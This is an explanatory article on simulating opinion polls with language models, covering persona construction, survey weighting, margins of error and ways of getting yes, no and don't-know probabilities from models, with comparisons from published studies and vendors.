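# Simulating survey ballots with a language model's probabilities of yes, no and don't know

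## What a simulated ballot is and what a survey of people measures

A simulated poll estimates public opinion with a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, instead of interviews. The researcher describes thousands of invented people to the model, gets the probability that each one would answer yes, no or don't know to a survey question, and uses those probabilities to draw each person's answer at random. Researchers call the general practice of surveying invented people silicon sampling.

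Suppose a survey asks whether the state should ban phones in public-school classrooms. A language model answers for a synthetic respondent, an invented person described to the model in a text called a persona. This one is a 47-year-old delivery driver in rural Wisconsin. He has a high-school diploma, is politically independent and votes in most elections. Suppose the model gives answer probabilities of 0.62 for yes, 0.27 for no and 0.11 for don't know. A computer then picks a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.62 means yes, a number from 0.62 to 0.89 means no, and anything higher means don't know. If the number is 0.71, the answer is no. That answer is one simulated ballot, and it counts as a no even though yes was more likely.

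If the researcher took the most likely answer instead of drawing one at random, a thousand personas with these probabilities would all answer yes, and the 38 percent who should have answered no or don't know would be missing from the poll.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the population, and write personas whose mix of ages, regions, parties and so on matches it.
2. Fix the wording of the question and the answers it allows.
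3. Obtain the answer probabilities for each persona from the model.
4. Settle what those probabilities stand for and how to treat don't know.
5. Draw one ballot per persona and count. The overall percentages are the poll's topline.
6. Compare the result with answers from real people, and correct it where the two differ.
7. Publish the result with the model, the prompt and the date of the run.

### Random samples, weights and the margin of error

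Much of this imitates what pollsters do with people. A pollster who wants to know what share of a country's adults favor a policy cannot ask them all, so she asks a random sample, a group whose members chance has selected. Suppose the true share is p. Count each yes as 1 and every other answer as 0. One randomly selected person's answer then has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n such answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the typical gap between the sample and the population. Pollsters usually multiply it by 1.96, which gives a band wide enough to catch the truth in about 95 samples out of 100:

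margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p at one half and 600 people, the margin of error is 4 percentage points. Surveying four times as many people cuts it to 2. The size of the population hardly affects the margin, which Recht (2026) remarks in *Polls Without People* often feels miraculous. He adds a condition that newspaper readers tend to miss: the margin holds only for a truly random sample, because its derivation assumes that people were selected by chance. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, a bigger sample brings the average closer to the wrong number, while the formula still gives a reassuringly small margin.

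Real samples fall short of the condition, some by much more than others. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, maintains a standing panel of real people who answer its surveys. In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* (2026), its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, explains that staff select addresses at random from a list of all US homes and write to them by post, so nobody can volunteer. Opt-in polls take anyone who signs up, and so attract people (and lately bots) who click through for the reward. Kennedy grants that the two kinds of poll can agree on a simple question put to all adults, such as presidential approval. Opt-in polls have given wrong results for young adults and rare behaviors.

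Even a careful survey gets no answers from most of the people it selects. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 5,166 of 5,602 panelists answered during one week in August 2026, a response rate of 92 percent. That rate covers only people already on the panel, and it falls to 3 percent after including everyone who ignored the recruitment surveys or later dropped out.

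Pollsters correct some of this error by weighting. Suppose people without a college degree make up 60 percent of a population but only 40 percent of the sample, and that half of them say yes, compared with 70 percent of graduates. The raw sample shows 62 percent yes. If the pollster counts each non-graduate 1.5 times and each graduate two-thirds of a time, to match the population, the result is 58 percent. As Recht explains, this correction assumes that within each group, the people who answered resemble those who did not. Pollsters also need reliable figures for the size of every group, and someone from every group in the sample. They rarely have both, so they fit statistical models to fill the gaps, and the choice of model can move an estimate by much more than the published margin of error. Weighting also widens the margin because some people's answers count more than others', which is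 probably why Pew states a margin of 1.6 points for its August survey when the simple formula gives 1.4.

Falling response rates make surveys of people more expensive, because pollsters have to approach more people for each answer. AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026), an essay by a machine-learning researcher, cites one provider's price of tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

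### What a language model does with words

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers run the program over enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next token. To write a sentence, the program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text, and computes the probabilities again.

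The probabilities a model assigns to the next word depend on all the text before it. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term silicon sampling, gives an example. After "Can you come", a model might assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas". Changing "come" to "eat" reverses the order. A persona uses the same effect on a larger scale. Placing a few lines about a conservative churchgoer before "In 2016, I voted for" shifts the probabilities of the candidates' names.

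To turn those numbers into a vote, Argyle and colleagues first dealt with the fact that several tokens can refer to the same candidate. They added up the probabilities of "Trump", "TRUMP", "Donald" and the other variants, did the same for the opponent, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. If one candidate's variants have a total probability of 0.30 and the other's have 0.20, with the remaining half on words that name neither, the rescaled figures are 0.60 and 0.40. Researchers can also get probabilities from a model in other ways, such as asking it to write them down. In each case the figure initially describes text, and a researcher has to check whether 0.60 also means that six in ten people of that description would vote for the candidate.

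### GPT-3 as an electorate

Argyle and colleagues had a reason for writing personas instead of asking the model outright how Americans vote. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they used, learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the country. Their solution separates two things. For a vote V and a backstory B,

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

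The second factor is how common each kind of person is. The model gets this wrong, so the researchers used the mix of people who took part in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US citizens. GPT-3 supplied only the first factor, how a person of a given kind votes, so the method's accuracy depends on how well GPT-3 estimates that.

They wrote a backstory for each participant from up to ten facts, among them race, age, ideology, party, church attendance and state. They then averaged the model's probabilities of a Republican vote and compared them with the participants' own reports:

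| Election | GPT-3, Republican share | ANES participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

"Out of One, Many" describes the bias as mild. That is fair for studying broad patterns, but the 2020 figure would have made a poor poll. Biden led by nearly 18 points among the survey's participants and by under 6 in GPT-3's simulation of them. 2020 was also the only one of the three elections held after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

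When Argyle and colleagues counted any probability above one half as a Republican vote, the model matched the participant's own vote in 85 to 89 percent of cases. The match was 97 percent among strong partisans but only 53 percent, about chance, among pure independents in 2020. A persona that includes "strong Republican" nearly gives away the vote, and personas help least with the voters who decide elections. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that the model could simulate a particular individual. They recommended it for trying out questions and hypotheses before surveying people, and noted that one of their three studies had cost $29.

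Writing in the same journal a year later, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT personas built from 7,530 ANES participants and asked how warmly each felt toward various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall averages looked sensible, but the answers varied too little. The researchers also estimated how traits such as age, income or party relate to warmth toward each group. Of these estimates, 48 percent differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of those ran in the opposite direction. The same prompt also gave different answers in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had updated the model in between.

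Bisbee and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Argyle and colleagues, who found that associations between survey answers in GPT-3's output closely tracked the human ones. The difference may be partly due to Argyle and colleagues' measure, Cramér's V. It captures how strongly two answers are associated but not the direction, so it could not have detected a reversed effect. The two teams also used different models, and Bisbee and colleagues asked for a score, whereas Argyle and colleagues' vote study used the model's probabilities.

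### Who buys and sells simulated answers

In *Opportunities and risks of LLMs in survey research*, Rothschild, Brand and colleagues (2024) described market adoption of synthetic responses as limited and counted only one paper on them at that year's main conference of US pollsters. They thought these responses were useful for pilot-testing a questionnaire but did not want them to replace human respondents.

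Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reports that the start-up Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. Its "agentic twins" are synthetic respondents that stand in for real consumers. The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of them to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*, quotes the founder of Aaru, a competitor, as saying that Aaru predicts outcomes better than surveys of people do.

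Established polling firms are also working with simulated respondents, but more cautiously. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* announces that Gallup is testing Simile's method and validating it independently. Ipsos agreed with a Stanford laboratory in 2025 to build twins from Ipsos's panel, according to Daily Research News Online's *Ipsos and Stanford to Develop Synthetic Data 'Twins'* (2025). YouGov sells twins of its panel members and has real members verify the output. Pew experiments with synthetic respondents to learn about them but publishes no polls based on them.

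Simulated ballots appeal to researchers for their speed and low price. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*, a vendor's sales document, lists "under 2 hrs" for its own product and weeks to months for a randomly selected panel. Simulation can also produce many ballots for rare groups. A group that makes up 2 percent of the population supplies about 20 people to a sample of 1,000, which gives a margin of error of about 22 points, whereas a researcher can write ten thousand personas for that group in an afternoon. But the extra ballots contain no extra information about the group, and Pew's test, *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), found synthetic surveys especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

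Pre-testing is the most defensible use of simulated ballots, because a survey of people follows and can expose the mistakes. But relying on simulated answers to plan that survey can make its sample too small. Bisbee and colleagues used ChatGPT's answers to calculate how many partisans a survey would need to detect a change in hostility between the parties, and got 33. The same calculation with human data gave nearly ten times as many, because ChatGPT's answers varied too little, which makes effects look easier to detect than they are.

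### Measurement or forecast

In late October 2026, Recht asked his seminar whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast, a question that clarifies much of the argument over these products. According to his *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), a measurement has to be tied to something that exists now and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts a quantity that has yet to occur, such as the number of ballots for a candidate. Forecasters don't need to talk to anybody. Some experts predict elections from the president's approval rating, economic growth and incumbency, and nobody objects as long as the predictions are good.

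A simulated poll is a forecast, because it contains no new observations of people. The answers come from the model's training text, the personas and whatever else the researcher puts in the prompt, and drawing ten thousand ballots adds no further information. The margin-of-error formula would give those ballots a margin of one point, but that measures only how far the draws stray from the model's own average. YouGov, which has a commercial interest in digital twins, states that simulations "cannot be assigned a margin of error". Allen Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The model produces a plausible answer within minutes, but no voter has given it. The answer could still be right. But if the debate changed minds in a way that earlier text gave no hint of, the model's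 answer can't reflect the change, while twenty phone calls to voters might reveal it.

Recht acknowledges that polls of people also rely heavily on modeling. Statisticians have long combined a model's prediction with a correction from a survey sample, and a pollster with complete faith in the prediction could discard the sample. With response rates as low as 3 percent, he argues, surveys increasingly reflect what experts believe about society. The line between simulated ballots and surveys of people is therefore blurrier than the polling industry likes to admit. They still differ, because people can answer as they please, so a weighted poll of 1,000 people can produce a result its designers did not expect.

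The distinction also determines how a simulated poll can be checked. A forecast of a vote can be checked against the official count, but a simulated poll of opinion, say about phones in classrooms, can only be checked against a survey of people, which has faults of its own. Pew found that synthetic and human answers differ, and Recht asks which of the two is right. The human answers have the better claim to being right, since they at least came from members of the public who had heard the question. In practice, then, a simulated opinion poll is a forecast of what a good human panel would answer, and researchers test it as one.

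## Choosing the population and writing the synthetic respondents

Before writing any personas, a researcher has to decide on the poll's population, its date, and the exact wording of its question. Adults in Wisconsin and people who will vote in Wisconsin are different populations, and they may answer a question about phones in classrooms differently. A human panel answers one particular wording, so the researcher can check the simulation only against a panel that got the same question and answer options.

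How closely a synthetic population matches official statistics depends on the date and definition of the population it is compared with. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-Korea is a set of one million invented South Koreans. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared its mix of sex, age group and province with official statistics. Subgroup shares differed by up to 1.8 percentage points from the resident register for April 2026, the month of the release, but by at most 0.6 points from the 2024 census count of Korean nationals. The register includes citizens living abroad, whom the census count excludes. South Korea had also aged between the two dates. On the register, people aged 70 and over went from 15.2 to 16.3 percent of adults in fifteen months.

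Errors of this size barely change a topline. If support for a phone ban is 30 points higher among people 70 and over than among other adults, a persona set that underrepresents them by 1.1 points puts the topline about a third of a point too low. Picking the wrong population can cause much larger errors. Biden's share of the two-party vote in 2020 was 59 percent among the ANES participants and about 52 percent in the country. A simulation that reproduced those participants perfectly but ignored the survey's weights would have overstated his share by about 7 points.

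### Where the traits come from

The safest method is to copy real people from a survey that publishes its individual records, writing one persona per participant, as Argyle and colleagues did with the ANES. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, copied 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Copying preserves real people's combinations of traits and adds party and ideology to the personas.

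Census records are larger and more accurate, and a researcher can draw from them in the same way. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a procedure in which a program draws age, gender, education, occupation, region and income together from census data, and a language model then writes the rest of the person's life to fit them. But the US census doesn't record party or ideology, so a researcher simulating a political poll still needs survey data for those.

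Sometimes a researcher knows only a group's overall percentages, such as the shares of women, Republicans and weekly churchgoers. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) designed a method for that case in *Random Silicon Sampling*. They created 5,441 personas by drawing values for eight traits at random from the traits' distributions among ANES participants, then had GPT-3.5 pick a candidate for each persona. Over ten repetitions, Biden averaged 57.4 percent of the vote, compared with 58.9 percent among the participants. Personas copied from individual participants gave 55.6 percent, so the random draws came closer to the participants' actual vote.

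It did much worse on other subjects. On ten more questions, about topics such as gun regulation and gay marriage, the synthetic answers were statistically indistinguishable from the participants' only for income inequality. When asked whether growing racial diversity makes the country better or worse, 90 percent of the synthetic respondents chose "better", compared with about 55 percent of white and of Black participants. Sun and colleagues attribute the mismatch to GPT-3.5's training to give harmless answers, which no choice of personas would fix.

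### Why traits must be drawn together

Sun and colleagues drew each trait separately, so a persona's party was independent of its ideology. The invented example below shows what can go wrong. Half the population are Democrats and half are liberals, and both columns of shares match those totals.

| Kind of person | Real share | Share if drawn separately | Would answer yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | 45% | 25% | 80% |
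| Conservative Democrat | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Liberal Republican | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Conservative Republican | 45% | 25% | 20% |

With the real mix of party and ideology, the topline is 48 percent yes. Drawing party and ideology separately gives 40 percent, because half the personas are then conservative Democrats or liberal Republicans, who make up a tenth of the real population.

If each trait added a fixed amount to the chance of a yes, drawing the traits separately would still give a correct topline, though the figures for Democrats or for liberals would be wrong. The topline also stays correct when one trait almost entirely determines the answer, which probably explains the good vote result. More than 99 percent of the synthetic Democrats voted for Biden and more than 99 percent of the synthetic Republicans for Trump, so correct party totals did much to make the vote count correct.

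Published persona sets have the same fault. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) checked NVIDIA's Korean and American sets. The share of women in the Korean set is correct to within a tenth of a percentage point, but only about 1 percent of its men aged 19 to 25 are on active military duty. In South Korea, conscription puts more than a quarter of men aged 19 to 22 in uniform. Women make up about half of the construction laborers in the American set, compared with about 4 percent in official figures. A user who checks only the totals will miss these errors. They occur because NVIDIA let sex, education, income and field of study influence a person's occupation independently of one another, as it discloses in its documentation for the Korean set.

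### Survey weights and repeated texts

When personas are copied from survey participants, the researcher can apply the survey weights by drawing participants at random, with chances proportional to their weights, and writing a persona for each draw. Alternatively, the researcher can write one persona per participant and multiply each simulated ballot by that participant's weight. Doing both counts the weights twice. Suchecki and Florès used no weights, which suited their purpose of comparing each persona with the participant it was copied from, but an average over their sample counts the smallest country as heavily as the largest.

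The effective sample size shows how much precision unequal weights cost:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 500 ballots at weight 1.5 and 500 at weight 0.5, that comes to 1,000² / 1,250, or 800.

Researchers can also reweight a persona set that doesn't match its target population, using official totals. When they have only totals for single traits, they usually use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one trait after another and repeats until all of them fit. In Song and Hong's study, raking cut the Korean set's largest possible error from 1.8 points to 0.7. The remaining error came from combinations of traits, which raking to single-trait totals does not correct.

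Two genders, four age bands, four regions and three parties give only 96 different persona texts. A poll of 10,000 respondents therefore uses each text about a hundred times, and the same text in the same prompt should get the same answer probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong for young Southern independent women, they should be wrong by the same amount for all of them.

The same formula measures the concentration, with each text's share of the respondents in place of the weights. Suppose ten of the 96 texts cover 5 percent of the respondents each and the other 86 split the remaining half evenly. The effective number of texts is then about 36, so a poll with "10,000 respondents" rests on roughly that many separate judgments by the model. The advantage is that the researcher needs to query the model only 96 times.

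Sun and colleagues suggest using at least 200 personas, because in their vote test a sample of 108 reversed the result and put Trump ahead. But the margin of error for 108 random draws is about 9 points, so chance can explain the reversal, and at 200 draws the margin is still about 7 points. Their 5,441 answers cost $0.70, so there is little reason to stop at 200.

People with the same traits also differ in ways that the random draw doesn't reproduce. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, formed groups of at least 100 real Americans who shared up to eight traits, generated 100 synthetic respondents with those traits, and compared complete sets of answers to 100 questions. With all six models in the main test, some real people's answers weren't close to those of any synthetic respondent. A simple statistical model covered the real people's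 answers better, but it had the advantage of being fitted to them.

### Thin personas and rich ones

A thin persona lists a few demographic facts. The survey company Verasight used thin personas in its first test of synthetic respondents, such as a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree, an income of $50,000 to $75,000 and moderate, independent politics. A rich persona adds what the person has said or done, such as past survey answers, an interview transcript or a shopping history. Vendors call a rich persona of one real person a digital twin.

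More detail should help, and Verasight tested how much. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) used 1,500 American adults from the company's panel, whose real answers were known. The researchers started with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the setup that had worked best in the first test. They then told the model to reason step by step and added whether each person had voted in the 2024 primaries and general election. Next they switched to GPT-5, and finally they added each person's real opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs.

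The richest version came within one point of the panel on which party people would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections. It was also the least accurate of the four on Trump's approval rating, where the original thin personas did best. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status, it missed by 11.3 points. Adding the tariff opinion improved the match with individual people but not with the totals, and Morris and colleagues suspect that the model put undecided people on the wrong side. Verasight sells surveys of people, so the result suits its business. Still, the last step was the only one that changed just the persona, and it made the estimate of Trump's approval less accurate.

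*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of personal detail bring simulated survey answers closer to real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, read records of real people's film reviews, purchases or survey answers, wrote a persona from each record and guessed the person's demographics. Thirty personas represented each demographic group, and the error was the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated group to match the real one. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, the error was 16.9 percent with no description of the person, 16.9 percent with personas from film reviews, 16.3 percent with personas from shopping histories and 15.1 percent with a single stated fact, such as "You are male".

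Some of the failure came from wrong guesses about demographics, which put women's records among the men, for example. Using the true demographics to assign personas to groups brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones in every case tested. The clearest gains came from personas written from 80 percent of a person's answers to the same survey, with the true demographics supplied. These beat the single-fact prompt on the remaining questions in all three random splits, by 0.8 to 2 points. The gain is modest, and few pollsters have the data it requires.

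In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well three language models could predict individuals' survey answers. They gave the models each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions from a telephone survey taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections, and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for always guessing the most common answer and 47.0 percent for a conventional statistical model trained on demographics alone. A random forest, a standard prediction method, reached 58.3 percent after training on about 960 people from the same survey.

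The language models' 52 percent accuracy is respectable, given that they had no training on the survey. It is a little under halfway from the naive guess's accuracy to the random forest's. But the prompts also included how the whole population had answered each question, which nobody polling on a new question would know. The models' accuracy ranged from 67 percent on which party is best at improving welfare to 23 percent on independence or unification with China, where the random forest reached 56 percent.

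Other tests of digital twins have equally mixed results. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with full personal histories predicted people's answers with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins with demographics alone and 0.734 for a model with no persona. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), one model deviated from the human reference about 40 percent more with a written summary of the person than with a short list of common facts. But *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that interview transcripts generally improved predictions of how consumers would react to advertising, and *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) reports that real answers to the same survey helped the strongest models substantially.

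Facts added to a persona seem to help more when they bear closely on the question. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing five facts per persona, using four surveys from the United States and Germany. Picking the five that correlated most strongly with answers to the question in existing survey data worked better than asking a language model to choose them. Personas also worked better on questions that divide people than on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

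### How a poor persona set shows, and a workable default

Some faults are visible before the model answers anything, such as group totals that miss the official ones, pairs of traits that rarely occur in real people, or a low effective number of texts. Others appear only in the answers. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models six facts, including party and ideology, about each participant in three US surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the real participants' answers. The 7.6 figure came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model they tested, so better models have not removed the problem.

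Removing the most influential trait doesn't fix this either. When Suchecki and Florès did so, the next most influential one took over on 13 of 15 questions. Bang and colleagues found that adding invented life stories, or a reminder that real people hold mixed views, mostly made answers more random. In one of the models they tested, personas treated this way were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as real people questioned twice, ten days apart. It worked better to give each persona lasting quirks, such as a low interest in politics or views on taxes to the left of its party. Even then, the simulated answers differed from the human ones more than two human samples differ from each other.

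A sensible default for a poll on a political question is to draw a few thousand participants, with probability proportional to their survey weights, from the latest good survey of the target population that publishes individual records. Each persona includes the participant's age, gender, race, education, region, party and ideology, plus their answers to the two or three survey questions that correlate most with the new one, but no invented biographical details.

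The researcher then compares single totals and two-way tables with official figures, and counts the distinct texts. After the run, the researcher uses the same survey to measure how strongly party predicts people's answers to a similar question. If party predicts the simulated answers several times as strongly, the topline may still be usable, but the breakdowns by group are not. A second run with party as the only fact takes little compute and is worth doing. If the topline barely moves, the other traits add very little.

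## Asking the model for the three probabilities

Once the personas are written, the researcher needs the probabilities of yes, no and don't know for each distinct text. Every method of getting them starts from the same material, shown here for the delivery driver from Wisconsin.

> Person: man, 47, delivery driver, lives in rural Wisconsin, high-school diploma, political independent, votes in most elections.
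>
> Survey question, October 2026: Should the state ban phones in public-school classrooms?
>
> Possible answers: Yes, No, Don't know.

### Repeating a single-answer prompt

The most obvious request has the model answer in the person's place:

> Answer the survey question as this person would. Reply with Yes, No or Don't know, and nothing else.

Each reply contains only one answer, so the researcher estimates the probabilities by sending the same request many times and counting the replies. For example, 13 yeses, 5 noes and 2 don't knows give estimates of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. If the model's chance of replying yes is 0.62, an estimate from 20 replies is typically off by about 11 percentage points, and one from 100 replies by about 5.

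A pollster could tolerate that, because a single reply per persona can serve as the ballot, and the random errors mostly cancel over thousands of personas. The more serious fault, which Bisbee and colleagues found in ChatGPT's scores, is that the replies vary much less than people's answers do. Even if the model has learned from its training text that about 62 percent of people similar to the driver favor a ban, it may reply yes nearly every time when it has to choose one answer.

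### Having the model write the numbers

A stated distribution avoids that choice. The request asks for all three numbers at once:

> Of 100 people who fit this description, how many would give each answer? Reply with three whole numbers that sum to 100, in the order Yes, No, Don't know.

A reply of 62, 27 and 11 gives the answer probabilities directly, though the researcher still has to check them against people's answers.

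In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Harvard researchers Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested how much the change of request matters. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the participants into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each group and question, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as a randomly selected member of the group. In a separate request, it stated the whole group's distribution once. A group such as "white conservative women" is in effect a persona with three facts, so this tests stated distributions for personas with little detail.

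In 77 percent of the 1,680 cases, one request for a distribution matched the real answers more closely than 20 single answers did. The distribution's average was also closer, by about a tenth of the answer scale. For many groups all 20 single answers were identical, which helped only when the real group was nearly unanimous, because the stated distributions were too spread out for those groups.

Asking for a one-sentence justification reduced the error slightly. A reminder that the distribution need not be symmetric or use every option did not, and it made the average answer a little worse. A statistical model given only the group, the prompt version and the question's text explained about half of the variation in the stated distributions' error on new questions, so a pollster could guess in advance which questions to put to people instead. The same approach failed completely for single answers.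 The study used only one small language model, and the survey came out seven months before the end of that model's training data.

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found a similar advantage on questions where people can tick every option that applies. Doudkin's company, Minds AI Labs, has a commercial interest in simulated panels, but Doudkin tested only other companies' models and argues against the way the industry usually validates such panels. The main analysis covers three questions, two American and one German. Panels of up to 500 personas, each with four demographic facts, answered every question both by ticking options and by giving each option a probability from 0 to 100.

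When personas ticked options from a list, some common answers never appeared. About 22 percent of real Americans in the survey had visited an emergency room, but in two of the five models no persona had. Across the three questions and all the models, 66 of 128 options got no ticks from any persona. When the models gave probabilities instead, every option got some support.

On the two American questions, asking for probabilities instead of ticked lists reduced the mean absolute error in all eight comparisons, by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points. This error is the average gap between the simulated and human percentages. On a question about life events, for example, the errors ranged from 8.8 to 11.8 points with ticked lists and from 2.1 to 5.3 with probabilities. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, did not explain the difference. When three models ran at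 both a low and a high temperature, the error of their ticked lists changed by less than half a point.

The German question was the exception. It allowed at most two ticks, so the real percentages summed to 192. Two of the three models gave probabilities that summed to 620 and 760, and their errors were much larger than with ticked lists. Scaling each persona's probabilities down to the permitted total reduced those errors from 26.8 to 3.5 points and from 35.5 to 5.2. Similarly, the researcher has to make the three probabilities for a yes/no/don't know question sum to 1.

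Probabilities also did worse than ticked lists on rare options, by 4.3 points on the rarest third of options, because models seldom give an option zero probability. This matters for "don't know", which may be rare among real respondents.

Verbal confidence labels are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. In an unfinished draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had models mark each simulated answer as high, medium or low confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini marked 89 percent of its answers as high confidence and got 72 percent of those right, hardly better than its 70.5 percent overall. GPT-4.1 nano marked only 43 percent as high confidence and got 81 percent of those right, compared with 70 percent overall. Because the same label corresponds to different accuracy in different models, a researcher cannot turn it into a probability without first checking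 it against real people's answers.

### Reading the token probabilities

The third method leaves the reply unwritten. The researcher sends the material with an instruction and the beginning of an answer:

> Answer the survey question as this person would. My answer is

and then reads the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. Suppose they are 0.40 for "Yes", 0.08 for "yes", 0.20 for "No", 0.04 for "no", 0.06 for "Don" (the start of "Don't know") and 0.02 for "Unsure". Adding up the variants gives 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, as Argyle and colleagues did with the names of the presidential candidates. These sum to 0.80, and dividing by that total gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

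The missing 0.20 is on other tokens, and rescaling assumes that it would have split in the same proportions, which it may not. If most of it is on "I", as the start of "I don't know", the share of undecided people should be closer to 0.28 than to 0.10. NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser*, a demonstration that reads option probabilities from small models, gives the same warning about its own numbers, which leave out any other answer the model might prefer.

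Some companies that host models return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, 20 in OpenAI's case, so the probability of an unlikely answer may be missing. Researchers can avoid this by running a model on their own machine and restricting it to the permitted answers.

The largest comparison of methods, *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), found evidence against using token probabilities. It used eight methods and ten open models (which anyone can download and run) to simulate 32 million answers to four surveys of people. Three methods used token probabilities. Three others had the model reply in a fixed format: one option, a line of reasoning followed by one option, or a stated distribution. In the last two, the model first wrote freely, and a second request turned its text into an option or a distribution.

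The table gives the errors that Ahnert and colleagues' regression implies for one of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, when the options were written as full words. The error is again the share of answers that would have to change to match the real ones.

| Survey | Options | Single answer | Stated distribution | Token probabilities, first token | Token probabilities after "My answer is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
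| US vote, 2016 | 3 | 36.8% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 32.4% |
| German vote, 2017 | 9 | 33.1% | 22.3% | 69.1% | 35.7% |
| German vote, 2025 | 10 | 23.5% | 22.3% | 84.6% | 41.3% |

The errors are averages over many groups, some as small as the participants from one US state, so part of each error is noise in the human figures. Stated distributions did best in all three rows. On the fourth survey, which had seven opinion questions with five-step scales, the methods differed by less than a hundredth of the scale, and a stated distribution was slightly worse than a single answer.

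Ahnert and colleagues advise against all use of token probabilities. Their results support that for long lists of parties, but less clearly for a question with three options, where reading the token after "My answer is" nearly matched the stated distribution. Their prompt may also have put the method at a disadvantage, because it told the model to respond only with the most probable answer option. A model that estimates that 62 percent of such people would say yes should then answer yes with near certainty, so its token probabilities won't show the 62 percent.

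Reasoning did not reliably help. Letting the model reason before choosing an option reduced the error clearly on the 2017 German vote but hardly at all on the others. Turning on reasoning mode in two of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes made the results worse. Methods with long written output also took orders of magnitude more computing time. The largest models in the study had about 70 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the best models of late 2026, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to those models.

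### Decision models

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns probabilities and writes no text. Others have followed. Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, compared it with four newer ones, Microsoft Decision 1, Clef, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. A request to Jev consists of a "state", which can be any text, and one or more questions about it. For the driver it looks like this in outline:

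> State: the description of the person and the date of the survey.
>
> Question type: Choice.
>
> Question: How would this person answer the survey question "Should the state ban phones in public-school classrooms?"
>
> Options: Yes, No, Don't know.

Jev returns a probability for each option, along with its top choice and a confidence score. A simulated poll needs only the three probabilities, because the top choice would bring back the uniform answers of the single-answer prompt.

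Jev also has a type for yes/no questions, called Noul, but it is unsuitable here because it returns only one number. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Noul takes a statement and returns a number between 0 and 1. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) says the name is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution of a single yes-or-no event. If Jev returns 0.62 for "This person would answer yes", the remaining 0.38 covers both no and don't know, and there is no way to tell how much belongs to each. Adding a second statement, "This person would answer no", doesn't solve the problem, because Jev evaluates every question in isolation. It could return 0.45 for that one, and the two numbers would sum to more than 1. With a three-option Choice question, the model has to divide a single total among all the answers.

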